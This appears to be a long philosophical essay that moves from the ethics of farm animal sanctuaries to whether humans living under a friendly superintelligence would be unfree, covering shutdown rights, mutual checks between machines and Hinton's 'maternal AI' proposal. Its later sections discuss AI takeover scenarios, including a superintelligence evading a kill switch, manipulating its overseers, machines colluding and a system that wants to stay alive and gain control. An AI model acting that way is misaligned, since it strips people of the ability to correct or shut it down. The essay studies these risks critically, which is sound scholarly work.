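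The Pig Preserve in Tennessee shows what more choice might involve. About a hundred pigs roam a hundred acres and form their own groups, and staff bring them extra food and treat the sick. By the Preserve's own account, "problem pigs" from other sanctuaries often stop fighting soon after they arrive, which suggests that crowding had caused much of the fighting. But the Preserve favours younger and healthier pigs, so its success may not carry over to a sanctuary with many old and lame ones.

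In *Sanctuaries as Refusal*, Weisberg doubts that a sanctuary must become a community to matter politically. She argues that every non-profit vegan sanctuary already refuses to treat animals as resources, whatever its founders think about politics. At one in Catalonia where she volunteered, staff had built a barn and pool for a disabled pig called Patricia and expected nothing in return. This is a good answer to the view that ordinary sanctuaries achieve nothing beyond rescue. It doesn't answer the complaint on behalf of a pig who wants to leave her pen, because a sanctuary can refuse to exploit her and still keep her there.

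### What the animals at VINE decided

VINE comes closer than most sanctuaries to the community model. It has no public tours, and many of its animals mix freely with other species. In April 2018, when VINE had over 600 animals of about 18 species on 100 acres, eight researchers spent four days there watching the animals, helping with feeding and fence-building, and asking the staff for stories. *Animal Agency in Community*, by Blattner, Donaldson and Wilcox, reports what they found.

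| Matter | What animals decided | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Two chickens made the infirmary their home after they recovered | Where the outer fences ran |
| Company | A sheep lived with the alpacas, and two emus kept to themselves | Which cows were too boisterous for the shared area |
| Health care | Birds disliked being caught in the open, so staff began checking them as they left the coop | Whether a sick animal had penicillin injections |
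| Risk | A frail cow kept asking to join the herd on rough ground, and staff let her | A rooster who was careless about predators had to sleep in the coop |
| Young | Some birds hid their nests and raised chicks | Which males to castrate, as a last resort |

Some of this evidence is easy to interpret. Chickens who refuse to leave the infirmary evidently like it there, and a cow who stands at the gate between two pastures wants someone to open it. Other interpretations are more speculative. Blattner and colleagues think VINE's animals share a norm of carefulness, because huge cows step over the hens at their feet even when all the animals are excited about food. They may be right, but the cows may simply dislike stepping on moving things.

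The researchers arrived expecting to find social norms and had little chance in four days to test other explanations. Donaldson had also been recommending this kind of sanctuary for years, and two of the researchers disclose that they had given VINE modest donations. Weisberg mentions that Pablo Castelló studied VINE for eight weeks and also found something like democratic politics there.

People at VINE decide who belongs to the community, even if the animals then do a good deal to shape it. The sanctuary rehabilitates roosters rescued from cockfighting, and it once had so many that co-founder pattrice jones said it felt "like a prison yard". Staff brought in 90 hens, and the bullying among the roosters stopped almost overnight. Blattner and colleagues give the hens much of the credit, because they preferred the gentler roosters. But neither the hens nor the roosters had a say in the decision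 to house them together.

### Whether a sanctuary is still captivity

VINE's other founder, Miriam Jones, is blunt about these limits. VINE says her chapter in *The Ethics of Captivity* (2014) came from years of work with its animals. In passages that Donaldson and Kymlicka quote, she lists the fences, enforced routines, forced sterilisation and force-feeding that sanctuaries impose, and says ethical people should find such decisions "extremely problematic". She calls the residents' small daily choices "fake freedoms".

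Donaldson and Kymlicka think the word "fake" is unfair, and the behavior of Autumn, an elderly cow at VINE, supports them. She dislikes the crush at breakfast, so she waits until the others have left the barn and then eats the grain that a staff member has saved for her. Her choice gets her a quieter meal. But Jones is right that a prisoner can also choose when to eat. To know whether an animal accepts life at a sanctuary, we need to see what she does when she can leave.

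Three turkeys at a small private sanctuary in Ontario had that chance because they belonged to a hardy old breed and could fly over the fence, which heavy modern turkeys can't do. Staff removed their eggs to prevent chicks, and one of the females eventually nested outside. She came back with a chick, stayed for a while, and then left with the chick and the other female to join a wild flock. The male remained and became devoted to two ducks. Nobody knows whether the females survived, but they had tried both ways of living before they left.

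How much blame a sanctuary deserves for its fences depends on why it needs them. If VINE's animals wandered off, neighbours might kill them or officials might impound them, and some would be easy prey for coyotes. The staff didn't cause these dangers, and taking down the fence wouldn't remove them. Abrell's *Interrogating Captive Freedom* quotes the philosopher Karen Emmerman, who says that even the best moral work is "tainted" when lifelong captivity is the most we can offer. That seems right as a judgement on what people have done to these animals, but it would be odd to blame sanctuary staff for the lack of anywhere better for them to go.

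The same thought applies to animals who once lived somewhere better. *Captive Wildlife Sanctuaries* describes ARK 2000, a 2,300-acre refuge in California where rescued elephants roam the foothills. Its operators still regard captivity there as far from ideal. Even that much land replaces only part of what an elephant lost when trappers took her from the wild. A sanctuary probably gives a hen from a battery farm more freedom than she has ever had, but this doesn't show that she has enough.

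### Births, eggs, meat and full barns

Nearly all sanctuaries prevent breeding, usually because each animal born there takes a place that could have saved another from slaughter. Donaldson and Kymlicka object that nobody would sterilise people in a refugee camp to make room for more refugees. They would rather sanctuaries find out what each animal wants, since an animal who wants to care for young does not have to give birth to them. At the VINE sanctuary, for example, a cow named Autumn who had lost nine calves on a dairy farm adopted a calf. Some animals also need protection from mating. Breeders have given some turkeys, for instance, such thin skin that a male shreds a female's back when he mounts her.

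How a sanctuary handles eggs shows how strictly it rejects use. Many sanctuaries feed a hen's eggs back to her to restore her calcium. Some also give hens hormonal implants, first developed for ferrets, to reduce the strain of laying, though the implants are expensive and controversial. Donaldson and Kymlicka see no exploitation in giving spare eggs to the sanctuary's cats and pigs, or in selling wool from sheep who need shearing anyway. I think the wool needs more caution than the eggs, because a sanctuary that relies on wool income has a reason to favor sheep who produce wool over sheep who don't when both need a home.

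Feeding cats and other carnivores creates a conflict that good management can't remove. Abrell counts it among the ways sanctuaries use death to support life, and Weisberg's definition of a vegan sanctuary makes an exception for these animals. If a cat needs meat as well as spare eggs, the sanctuary pays for the slaughter of animals much like its residents. Its staff might reply that she would eat meat wherever she lived, but that defence fails if she would otherwise have been put down.

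Sanctuaries also have to turn most animals away. Some choose one or two of each species to show visitors the whole range of farming, and some choose badly damaged animals because they show its effects most clearly. Donaldson and Kymlicka would instead consider which animals would thrive there and whether crowding would harm the existing residents. The Pig Preserve gives each pig about an acre, while VINE keeps six times as many animals, many of them birds, on the same amount of land. Giving residents more room means refusing more animals, and a refused pig will often go to slaughter. Donaldson and Kymlicka's test also favours healthy animals, so those whom breeding has harmed most may be admitted last.

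Abrell calls sanctuary animals "sacrificial citizens" because each gives up something for the others. The phrase describes the costs accurately, but citizens usually have some chance to object to the sacrifices they make, and the animals do not.

### Keeping animals whom others bred

A well-run sanctuary meets Healey and Pepper's two conditions for legitimate power over a hen, because its staff did not create her need and they act for her sake, provided that they don't keep her on show for donors when she would rather hide. So custody without use can apparently be just, at least towards an animal who already exists and has nowhere safer to live.

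Most sanctuaries also have nobody outside who can overrule a founder's mistakes. VINE's staff make important decisions in the barn, surrounded by the animals, so that they don't come to think of them as abstractions. This may well make the staff more considerate, but it doesn't give the animals any power to reject a proposal. Donaldson and Kymlicka also suggest appointing an advocate to question every restriction, and consulting outside experts. An advocate who could block a decision would give a sanctuary's residents much of the protection that an independent guardian gives a pet.

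Sanctuaries provide much less evidence about breeding, because they get nearly all their animals from people who bred them for other reasons. If farming ended, a sanctuary that allowed no births would empty within a generation, as Francione would wish. One that bred replacements could no longer claim to be meeting only needs that others had created. The chicks who hatch in hidden nests at VINE are an intermediate case. Nobody there set out to produce them, but the staff chose not to take the eggs and will have to look after any chick who can't manage alone.

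## Whether humans under a friendly superintelligence would be unfree

The animals at a sanctuary depend on people whose decisions they cannot overrule. Some technologists have expected humans to end up in a similar position. In Life magazine, Darrach (1970) warned that a computer in charge of a country's economy or nuclear defences might rank its own efficiency above its ethical obligations. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, told him that once computers got control, humans might never get it back and would survive only as long as the computers allowed it. Minsky said, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

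Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, came to like the idea. ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets* reports that he told a conference in 2015 that people want to be "the family pet and be taken care of all the time". He had begun feeding his own dog steak and chicken every night, on the principle of doing as he would be done by. According to TIME's *Apple's Co-founder*, he reasoned that very intelligent machines would know they had to preserve nature, and that humans are part of nature. (Humans know that hens are part of nature too, which has not done hens much good.)

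Wozniak thought all this was hundreds of years away. Rost (2026) reports in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that by 2026 the leaders of major AI laboratories were projecting superintelligence within years. He also cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for an even chance of machines that merely match humans. He adds that such forecasts do not show that anyone will build a superintelligence.

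### Sparrow's argument

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks Wozniak's future would be a disaster even if everything went as well as it could. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Philip Pettit's theory of freedom to a friendly superintelligence, meaning one that reliably wishes humans well. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A being dominates us if it can interfere in our choices at will, whether or not it ever does.
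2. If a being dominates us, we are unfree.
3. A superintelligence could interfere in almost any human choice and defeat our attempts to stop it.
4. Making it friendly would change what it wanted to do to us, but not what it could do.
5. So humans living under a friendly superintelligence would be unfree.

Sparrow concludes that people who care about freedom have a strong reason to halt research that might produce a superintelligence. He allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become its pets, but he thinks we should see that prospect as a threat. He takes the third premise from the people he is criticizing, who worry about making a superintelligence friendly because they think nobody could restrain an unfriendly one. Sparrow has no firm view on whether such a machine is likely.

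Sparrow's conclusion doesn't require humans to become weaker or poorer. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, points out that even if machines would gain vast power, it doesn't follow that humans would lose theirs. Under a friendly superintelligence, people might cure diseases and travel to places they cannot reach now. Sparrow could accept this and still object that they would do these things only with its permission. The objection isn't to needing help, since Pettit distinguishes self-sufficiency from independence of another's will. Relying on a drug that a machine designed doesn't in itself make a patient unfree, but she is unfree if the machine can withhold the drug whenever it likes.

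Sparrow also says that to be a pet is to be enslaved. That seems too strong for a contented dog, but the argument about humans doesn't depend on it. Unlike the dog, humans would know about the superintelligence's power over them, and many would mind it even if no harm came of it.

Sparrow expects this knowledge to make people try to please the machine, much as dogs try to please us, and to make it hard for them to plan while wondering how it might react. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies republican ideas to existing AI, describes the same effect in a slave who anticipates his master's wishes, so that the master controls him without interfering. But people would have little reason to grovel to a machine they justifiably trusted to stay friendly. If its friendliness were certain, Sparrow's complaint would mostly be about human status.

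### Whether good motives could remove the domination

Sparrow argues that even a friendly superintelligence that interfered only for our good would be like a benevolent dictator, who is still a dictator because his subjects keep their liberties only as long as he chooses.

A superintelligence might instead ask people what they wanted and do it, like a civil service under an elected parliament. Sparrow finds some merit in this idea, but he thinks a government's power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". This means that the government must justify itself in terms that citizens accept, and that they must be able to stop it when they are not convinced, if necessary by overthrowing it. Suppose a superintelligence asks a country to vote on whether it should dam a river, and leaves the river alone when the voters refuse. If it complied only because it chose to, the voters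 advised it but had no power to stop it.

Some researchers hope to build a machine that wants to serve humans and never wants to change that desire. Sparrow admits this case strains our intuitions about freedom, but he still thinks the machine would dominate us, because it could harm us if it wanted to. We would be free only if it could not act against our interests, presumably because its design prevented it from wanting to.

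Sparrow doubts that a machine with such limits on its desires would count as an agent, and he doubts that engineers could impose such limits on a superintelligence. He also fears that any mistakes in its motives would become permanent if the motives couldn't change. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer illustrates this danger with a story about humans who faithfully serve ants. The humans spear an anteater and feel deeply satisfied. Later the ants start dying in large numbers for no obvious reason. The humans don't know whether this calls for a response, so they go on doing their usual tasks well while the colonies collapse.

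Another problem with fixed motives is that somebody has to choose them. If a company's engineers chose them, everyone born afterwards would live on terms they had not set and could not revise, just as dogs live on whatever terms the first wolves near human camps supposedly accepted.

Engineers might instead try to give the machine a good character and let it use its own judgement. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) argues that this would make the machine harder to control. If modern followers of Aristotle are roughly right, a highly intelligent agent flourishes only by pursuing complex projects, which give it a sense of dignity and some willingness to resist arbitrary interference. Such a machine might demand a good reason before letting anyone alter it. Engineers could try to leave these traits out, but then other people could more easily push the machine into unsafe behaviour.

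### Luck's comparison with God

The philosopher Morgan Luck thinks a great deal depends on whether Sparrow is right that even a friendly superintelligence would dominate us. If so, we could refuse to build one without estimating the risk of disaster, just as we could refuse to board a flight whose best possible outcome was a hijacking that everyone survived. But Luck argues in *Freedom, AI and God* (2024) that Sparrow's premises prove too much. If we should want to be free, and so should not want anything to dominate us, then we should not want God to exist either, yet many people do, including some who don't believe in God.

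To avoid arguments about particular scriptures, Luck uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Such a being would also be perfectly good, because it would always know the best action and no irrational impulse would stop it from taking that action. Luck then looks for a difference between God and the machine that would let Sparrow object only to the machine.

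| Possible difference | A friendly superintelligence | God |
|---|---|---|
| Good motives | It might interfere only for our benefit, but we could not control how | We could not control God's interference either |
| Consultation | It might listen to us, but we could not overthrow it | We could not overthrow God |
| Limits on desire | If it cannot want to harm us, Sparrow doubts that it is an agent | God cannot want to do wrong, yet most people who discuss God call him an agent |
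| The eyeball test | We could not look it in the eye as an equal | We are even further from being God's equals |

Luck finds no difference that supports Sparrow's argument. He adds that most of us are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this stops us from being agents. This answers Sparrow's doubt about agency well, but it doesn't show that engineers could build such limits or choose the right ones.

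But Luck's comparison overlooks how we would know that the machine was good. Swinburne's God is good by definition, while engineers would have to make a machine friendly and then find out whether they had succeeded. Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) reply, in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, that Luck's approach is highly problematic if we understand how a superintelligence works, and even more so if we don't. They are surely right to worry about the second case, because people who could not understand the machine would struggle to tell a good ruler from one that only seemed good.

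Sparrow could also accept the comparison with God and say that the loss of freedom is one reason not to want God to exist, but that other reasons outweigh it. The benefits of a friendly superintelligence might then outweigh the loss of freedom too, so he would have to compare the two. In his paper, he says only that these benefits would need to be "spectacular".

### Whether we should want to be completely free

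Luck responds by rejecting the premise that we should want to be free, at least without limit. He imagines that a friendly superintelligence helps humans develop technologies that give them endless luxury but slowly corrupt them. To protect this luxury, humans decide to attack every alien civilization that has a superintelligence or might soon build one. If the superintelligence cannot act against human interests, humans destroy or dominate all other sentient life, but if it can, it stops them.

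The second future is clearly better, although the machine in it dominates humanity. Luck concludes that we should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as we can be while still allowing a being that interferes only when it is right to. He finds a precedent in Anca Gheaus's argument that removing all of parents' unchecked power over their children would deprive the children of intimacy and adequate care. She favours raising children with as little domination as possible, rather than none. Luck claims only that domination is sometimes permissible, not that adults resemble children.

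A republican can reply that stopping an atrocity doesn't normally require domination. Police officers stop murderers under laws that citizens can change. Humans might likewise ask a machine in advance to restrain them, as the man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet. But he can have his key back after a day, and Luck's corrupted humans would certainly ask the machine to release them. Making them wait ten years for their release would prevent an attack launched in a panic, but not one that humanity still wanted ten years later. To prevent that attack too, the machine would need power that humans could not take back.

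Luck has therefore described a case where some domination is better than none, but it supports only a narrow power. A machine could stop humans from attacking other civilizations without deciding where they lived or whether they had children. Gheaus's standard of least domination would rule out that wider power, just as it would rule out parents controlling far more of a child's life than her care required.

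Luck thinks that building a friendly superintelligence might be very bad, but that if the machine was the right kind of agent, the loss of freedom would not be the reason. He isn't particularly confident that it would be the right kind. People would have to settle that question before they gave the machine power they could not take back, so the possibility that it would be a good master gives them little reason to stop looking for ways to avoid having a master.

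### A shutdown right that works

On Pettit's theory, power does not dominate people if they control it, and the obvious way to control a machine is being able to switch it off. Rost considers a superintelligence that has a limited role in government, tries to do its job, and is subject to a constitution that lets humans suspend or dissolve it. He argues that this legal right would not prevent domination if humans could not use it in practice.

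His historical comparison is with Cincinnatus, whom the Romans made dictator in 458 BC. Cincinnatus ended the military crisis within sixteen days and resigned at once, though he could have served six months. He lived among people who expected him to step down and could punish him for refusing. A superintelligence might be immune to such pressure.

Rost describes several reasons why a machine might let humans switch it off. It might value being open to correction, or conclude that accepting correction keeps people's trust. Either would make us safer, but Sparrow would say that we were still at its mercy, because it could change its mind. The machine might instead be too weak to resist, but then it is not the superintelligence we were worried about. The only other possibility is a constraint that holds however clever the machine becomes, and Rost says nobody has demonstrated one that works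 on a superintelligence. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), an article on legal theory, similarly calls the kill switch a comfort "only while machines remain fallible", since a superintelligence might predict attempts to use it or manipulate the people in charge of it.

Even an off switch that always worked might be useless. Minsky told Darrach that turning off a system that ran a country's economy would be like cutting off the country's food supply. He added that it would leave the United States at the mercy of the Russians, whose research was only about three years behind. Suppose a machine runs a country's hospitals and power stations and will obey any vote to shut it down. If thousands of patients would die in the first week, the voters don't have much of a choice. For a real choice, they would need staff who could take over, and probably regular practice, such as a week each year when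 people ran the hospitals themselves.

Individuals could also lose the ability to manage without the machine. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes a scenario in which people tired of making decisions let an AI choose their dinners, partners, jobs and votes, until they become "happy slaves". A woman who always takes the machine's advice is not yet under its domination if she could easily stop, but after forty years she may no longer know how to decide without it.

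A single superintelligence could seize power without persuading anyone else, unlike a soldier in a democracy. Sparrow's standard might still seem too strict for any government to meet, because the soldiers of most democracies could seize power if they all agreed to, and citizens are safe partly because the soldiers don't want to. But a coup needs thousands of people to trust one another, and any of them can refuse or warn the government.

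### Machines that check one another

People might restore something like the soldiers' position by building several superintelligences. Rost analyses only one system, but he suggests that several with different aims could check one another, which might reduce domination and would prevent one failure from causing everything to fail. Suppose there are three, from different makers, and any two can stop the third. None of them could then do serious harm alone, as with Juno's owner, guardian and tribunal.

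The arrangement would work only while the machines stayed independent. They might all have learned the same mistakes from the same data, or find it easier to make deals with one another than with us. And even if they checked one another perfectly, humans would not be in control. A commenter on the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's blog makes this complaint about Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which humans live in luxury among vastly superior machines called Minds. In the commenter's view, the humans are beloved pets, because only other Minds have any power over a Mind. If several Minds want to start a war, no human can stop them.

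To avoid this, humans would have to direct the checks. For example, the machines might be able to block one another's actions but need human approval to begin anything important. Before deciding, people could hear the machines argue against each other, as a jury hears rival experts. Jurors don't need to be able to do the science themselves, as long as they can follow the dispute.

Rost doubts that they could. He distinguishes reasoning that is opaque because we lack the tools to inspect it from reasoning that no human mind could follow even with full access. Better tools might solve opacity. When a central bank is secretive, legislators can still question its governor, check the inflation figures and replace him. But if people could not follow a superintelligence's reasoning, they could not judge its explanations, its results or the case for replacing it. Rost thinks republicans would then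 need a new theory of what it means to contest power, as well as better institutions.

### Limits that humans could enforce

Humans might do better to stop any machine from acquiring so much power. Rost suggests confining it to tasks whose outcomes people can assess. Doctors can test whether a vaccine works even if nobody understands how the machine designed it, but nobody could test a fifty-year plan for the world economy until it was too late. People could also keep control of weapons, electricity and computer chip factories.

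Such limits would tend to erode. Rost expects legislatures to give more and more tasks to a machine that does its first ones well. In an emergency it might exceed its powers, and a grateful public would approve afterwards. Its tasks would also be hard to separate, since preventing epidemics, for example, involves farming, travel and housing. Each extension of its powers might be lawful and sensible, but together they could leave people with very little to decide.

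Limits are easier to enforce while machines still need us. The Victorian writer Samuel Butler thought machines might be kind to us because they could not survive without us. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) finds that such dependence can favour good behaviour, but only if people give priority to well-behaved systems when restoring them after failures, and the systems cannot easily restore themselves. Sufficiently autonomous machines could go on multiplying while humans declined.

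Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* argues that AI systems are currently the domesticated ones, because people decide which to develop and release. As long as people make that choice, they have what *Digital Domination* calls "antipower", the ability to exercise power over whatever governs their lives. They would lose it if AI systems began choosing their own successors.

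People would therefore have to set these limits before any machine could override them. Sparrow would go further and reconsider the research itself, which is the safest course if he is right about what a superintelligence could do. But a machine that could only propose vaccines for doctors to test would dominate nobody, however intelligent it was. It would be hard to make sure that it could not do anything else, such as persuade the doctors to let it do more.

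## What the other theories imply for humans who depend on a superintelligence

Suppose nobody sets those limits in time. A century or two later, people live to about 120 in good health. A superintelligence grows their food, runs their hospitals and settles their disputes. It treats them kindly, and they have no way to remove it. One of them, Ines, is 60 and expects to spend another eight years restoring a wooden boat.

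Robert Sparrow would call Ines unfree, and Morgan Luck might reply that she shouldn't want complete freedom. But animal ethicists argue about more than freedom. Most of them were writing about hens and dogs, so applying their theories to Ines extends their arguments in ways they might reject.

### How people could come to depend on a machine

Ines's situation could arise without a machine seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well today largely because they depend on people's work. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%. A shopper can count on finding coffee because she has money to spend, and she has money because somebody will pay for her work.

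If AI does that work better and more cheaply, firms that insist on human oversight will lose to firms that don't. People will stop training for jobs they expect machines to take. A state that taxes AI profits instead of wages will have less reason to care what its citizens want. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which people, like Ines, stay well off but lose influence over the economy.

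*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while machines still needed human engineers, people would keep some of their leverage.

### Welfare, usefulness and death

Welfarists who accept a well-kept hen's life would find little wrong with Ines's, provided her welfare depends only on how she feels. Most people think human welfare includes more than that. Alasdair Cochrane, for instance, thinks Truman Burbank would be better off free even though he is content. *When Autonomy Breaks* argues that no reward can make up for losing autonomy. That seems too strong. The same paper cites insurance data in which Waymo's driverless cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers, and someone who gives up driving for that reason has made a sensible trade. Ines's trade is harder to defend because she gives up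 autonomy in nearly everything.

Ines's comfort may also be less secure than it looks. Bernard Rollin thought that farmers treated animals well only while it was profitable, and Kulveit and colleagues argue much the same about how institutions treat people. Once a machine no longer needs Ines, only its goodwill keeps her comfortable, so even a welfarist has reason to want people to keep some power.

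The larder argument hardly applies to Ines, whose parents had her because they wanted a child. But suppose the machine bred people because studying them improved its forecasts, and gave them lives as good as hers. They would owe their existence to its demand for humans, as Leslie Stephen's pig owes his to the demand for bacon. As with the pig, this would not justify the machine in harming them later.

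Breeding dependent humans might itself be wrong. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) considers the reverse case, in which a company creates a conscious AI called Emma for its own purposes. Loving parents can justify having a child partly because they do it for the child's sake, and because raising her is an important part of their own lives. The company has no plans to care for Emma in this way, has no welfare of its own, and can't appeal to a person's freedom to have a family. A machine that bred humans for their usefulness would also lack the parents' justification, unless it had a welfare that raising them could improve.

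Suppose next that the machine painlessly killed Ines in her sleep and had an equally happy person raised in her place. A utilitarian who counted only total happiness would have to permit this, if nobody else found out and became afraid. On Jeff McMahan's account, Ines's plans count against killing her, because they connect her strongly to her future self, who would have sailed the boat.

Suppose each of Ines's remaining 60 years would contain 10 units of welfare. If we discount her future by only 5%, her interest in living on is worth 570 units. A replacement would enjoy 600 units over the same years, but if good in new lives counts for a quarter as much, as in the pig's case, that is worth 150, so Ines's interest outweighs it. With a 90% discount, her interest would be worth 60, and the replacement's welfare would outweigh it.

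Ines would keep her memories and friendships whatever happened to the boat, so her discount should never approach a pig's. But a machine that made every decision for people might gradually leave them with fewer plans, which on this account would weaken the case against killing them. Tom Regan's theory avoids that result because it gives Ines a right to life whether or not she has plans.

### Who made people dependent

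Gary Francione objects to creating permanent dependants, and any child born in Ines's city will depend on the machine for life. Taken literally, his argument implies that Ines's neighbours should stop having children, however happy the children would be.

Francione would probably resist this. In his essay for The Abolitionist Approach, he calls human dependence of any kind qualitatively different from that of animals bred to have no independence. A pug can't train away the breathing problems that people bred into it, but Ines could learn to grow food. Her dependence comes from how the machine runs the city, so the obvious remedy is to run the city differently. But Ines lacks the enforceable rights that Francione thinks protect dependent humans, so an abolitionist should condemn the arrangement, even if not the births.

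Under Healey and Pepper's Source Constraint, the verdict depends on who is to blame for people's needs. The machine's power over patients fails the constraint if it drove human doctors out of work to make itself indispensable, but may pass if people closed the medical schools themselves because the machine's treatment was better. On Kulveit and colleagues' account, companies, governments and customers would probably share the blame, since each responds to pressure from the others.

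A machine that was not at fault for humans' dependence at first could still lose its legitimacy. If it could train human doctors but didn't because it preferred to be needed, it would be like a parent who kept a healthy child dependent, and it would be responsible for the dependence from then on.

### Members of a society or residents of a sanctuary

*When Autonomy Breaks* compares people under a benevolent AI to people under a conservatorship, in which a judge gives a guardian control over someone's money and personal decisions. The singer Britney Spears lived under one for 13 years, with her father as guardian. In the paper's example, a driverless car refuses to take you to your best friend's birthday party on a rainy night because the roads are dangerous.

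By contrast, a car built on Donaldson and Kymlicka's idea of dependent agency might warn Ines about the rain, offer to drive slowly and let her choose. By their reasoning about domesticated animals, a society that has taken away people's other ways of living owes them full membership. Ines could then claim a secure home, public services and a part in making the rules.

Ines would need a say in the rules that matter most. If she and her neighbours could vote on the harbour's opening hours but not on the machine's powers, they would be no better placed than Bauböck's sheep, who help to run a village common but have no say in parliament.

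Suppose instead that the machine took people in after a war had ruined their farmland. It would resemble a good sanctuary, because it would be meeting a need it hadn't created and would gain nothing from the people it kept. This seems acceptable as emergency care. But a sanctuary's fences are easiest to justify when its residents have nowhere safer to go, so the machine should help people leave as the land recovered. It also couldn't justifiably sterilize people to save space, as some sanctuaries do with their animals, because people have a much stronger claim than animals do to decide whether to have children.

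### Hinton's maternal machine

The computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton argued at a conference in August 2025 that AI should care for people as a mother cares for her baby (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). Hinton expects any capable AI to try to stay alive and gain control, and he thinks people should stop trying to dominate it. He called a mother and her baby the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

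Hinton later told a Toronto audience that AIs must care more about us than about themselves. On one of his slides, he looked forward to humans realizing "their full but rather limited potential", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*.

In October 2026 he explained why a machine that could rewrite its own code might leave its concern for us intact. He compared it to a mother whose baby is crying. She may wish she could sleep, but she doesn't wish to lose her instincts, because she knows that the baby would suffer (Magdaleno, 2026, *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*).

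Harrison Dupré objects in *The "Godfather of AI" Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity* that maternal instinct may not exist in the form Hinton imagines, since many mothers learn to love their babies over time. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because Hinton's plan depends on whether engineers can produce lasting care, not on whether human mothers are born with it.

Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, assumes that machines must learn care. In a small simulated world, a network can pursue its own task or bring water to thirsty people. It learns to score each action by the harm it might lead to, and a veto blocks actions that score badly, however large the network's own reward. If the water is poisoned and two steps remain before the deadline, the only action allowed is swapping the water. Handing over the original water would poison someone, and continuing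 its own task would leave the network too little time to help safely.

In a further experiment that added speech, the protected networks did no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. But Balogh defined harm in advance, his water world has only 27 kinds of situation to judge, and he offers no guarantee for worlds he hasn't specified. He also didn't test whether the care would last in a network more capable than its teacher.

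Even if engineers succeeded, people would have the kind of control a baby has over her mother, not the kind that Ines lacks. A baby can get her mother's attention by crying, but the mother decides what the cry means and what to do about it. Hinton's proposal is mainly a plan for human survival, and it would leave people as dependent as before.

Good mothers also try to raise children who can manage without them. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, argues that a good caregiver supports the other person's growing ability to run her own life, while distorted care makes her passive. He takes the term "enfeeblement" from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who feared that people would become passengers on a cruise ship run by machines. Russell worried about lost knowledge, but Rousse worries more that people would stop caring about anything,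 because caring takes skills that need practice: being moved by something unexpected, putting a concern into words, committing oneself without guarantees, and keeping promises to others.

Suppose Ines finds a rotten plank in her boat. The machine could replace it overnight, or it could show her how to cut a new one and let her risk ruining the wood. On Rousse's account, teaching her is better. He adds that ethical care requires accountability and non-domination, so even a machine that teaches her very well falls short of ethical care if nobody can dismiss it.

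His account also contains a tension. He agrees with the writer Brian Christian that carers must often put a person's good before her immediate wishes. Ines can argue with a friend who does this, or walk away, but a machine she can't remove will prevail whenever they disagree about her good. Under Joan Tronto's requirement of responsiveness, the machine should change course when Ines objects, but she can't make it do so.

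The theories make quite different demands on the machine:

| Theory or argument | Verdict on Ines's situation | What the machine would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Welfarism | Acceptable while lives go well | Keep them going well |
| The larder argument | Gives no licence to harm her | Treat people it bred as well as any others |
| Painless killing | Killing her would be wrong on most views | Let people live out their lives |
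| Abolitionism | An unjust arrangement | Restore people's independence and breed nobody for dependence |
| The Source Constraint | Depends on who caused the need | Avoid creating or prolonging the need |
| Co-citizenship | Unjust without a real say | Submit its own powers to a vote |
| Care ethics | Inadequate, however kind | Build people's abilities and answer to them |
| Sanctuary | Acceptable in an emergency | Help people leave when they safely can |

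### Whether designed contentment would remove the wrong

A superintelligence might try to avoid these complaints by shaping people so that they never mind its power. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) considers the reverse case, where humans design AIs that matter morally and love to serve. These imagined servants are as intelligent as we are, enjoy their work and could leave at any time. He argues that creating them would still impair their autonomy, because everything they want depends on what some human wants, and their makers gave them those desires for the makers' own benefit.

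Bales borrows a case from the philosopher Alfred Mele about changing someone who already exists. Beth is a graduate student who is thriving in her own way but doesn't work very hard. Her dean hypnotizes her until her mind closely resembles that of Ann, an industrious classmate. Ann seems autonomous but Beth no longer does, because they came to have similar minds in different ways. If the machine altered Ines's mind so that she stopped resenting it, it would do to her what the dean did to Beth.

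The case of people whom the machine designed before birth is harder to judge. They would not be servants, since a contented sailor, for example, wants to sail rather than to please the machine. So Bales's objection about borrowed desires does not apply to them. His objection about the makers' motives would still apply if the machine designed them to give it less trouble.

Bales's own view is more permissive if the superintelligence wants the people it designs to flourish. He suspects that designed beings can keep their autonomy if their maker chose their goals for their own good and left them substantial freedom to decide how to pursue it. Giving people a naturally sunny temperament might meet those conditions, but making them accept the machine's rule so firmly that no amount of thought could change their minds would not, because they would be unable to question whether it should rule them,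 which is what they most need to be able to ask.

The machine might reply that they have no complaint, since they could not have existed with different characters. Bales answers that an act can wrong someone without leaving her worse off. For example, a husband may wrong his wife by changing her restaurant order to something healthier while she is away from the table, even if the meal does her no harm. Bales also relies on Kavka's case of the slave child.

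Bales does not think his argument condemns breeding labradors to enjoy retrieving. Labradors have many desires that don't depend on ours, and he thinks respecting their simpler kind of agency probably requires something different. The first reason might also excuse a machine that bred contented sailors, but the second would not, because the sailors could think about their situation as well as Ines can.

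### How far the comparison with animals holds

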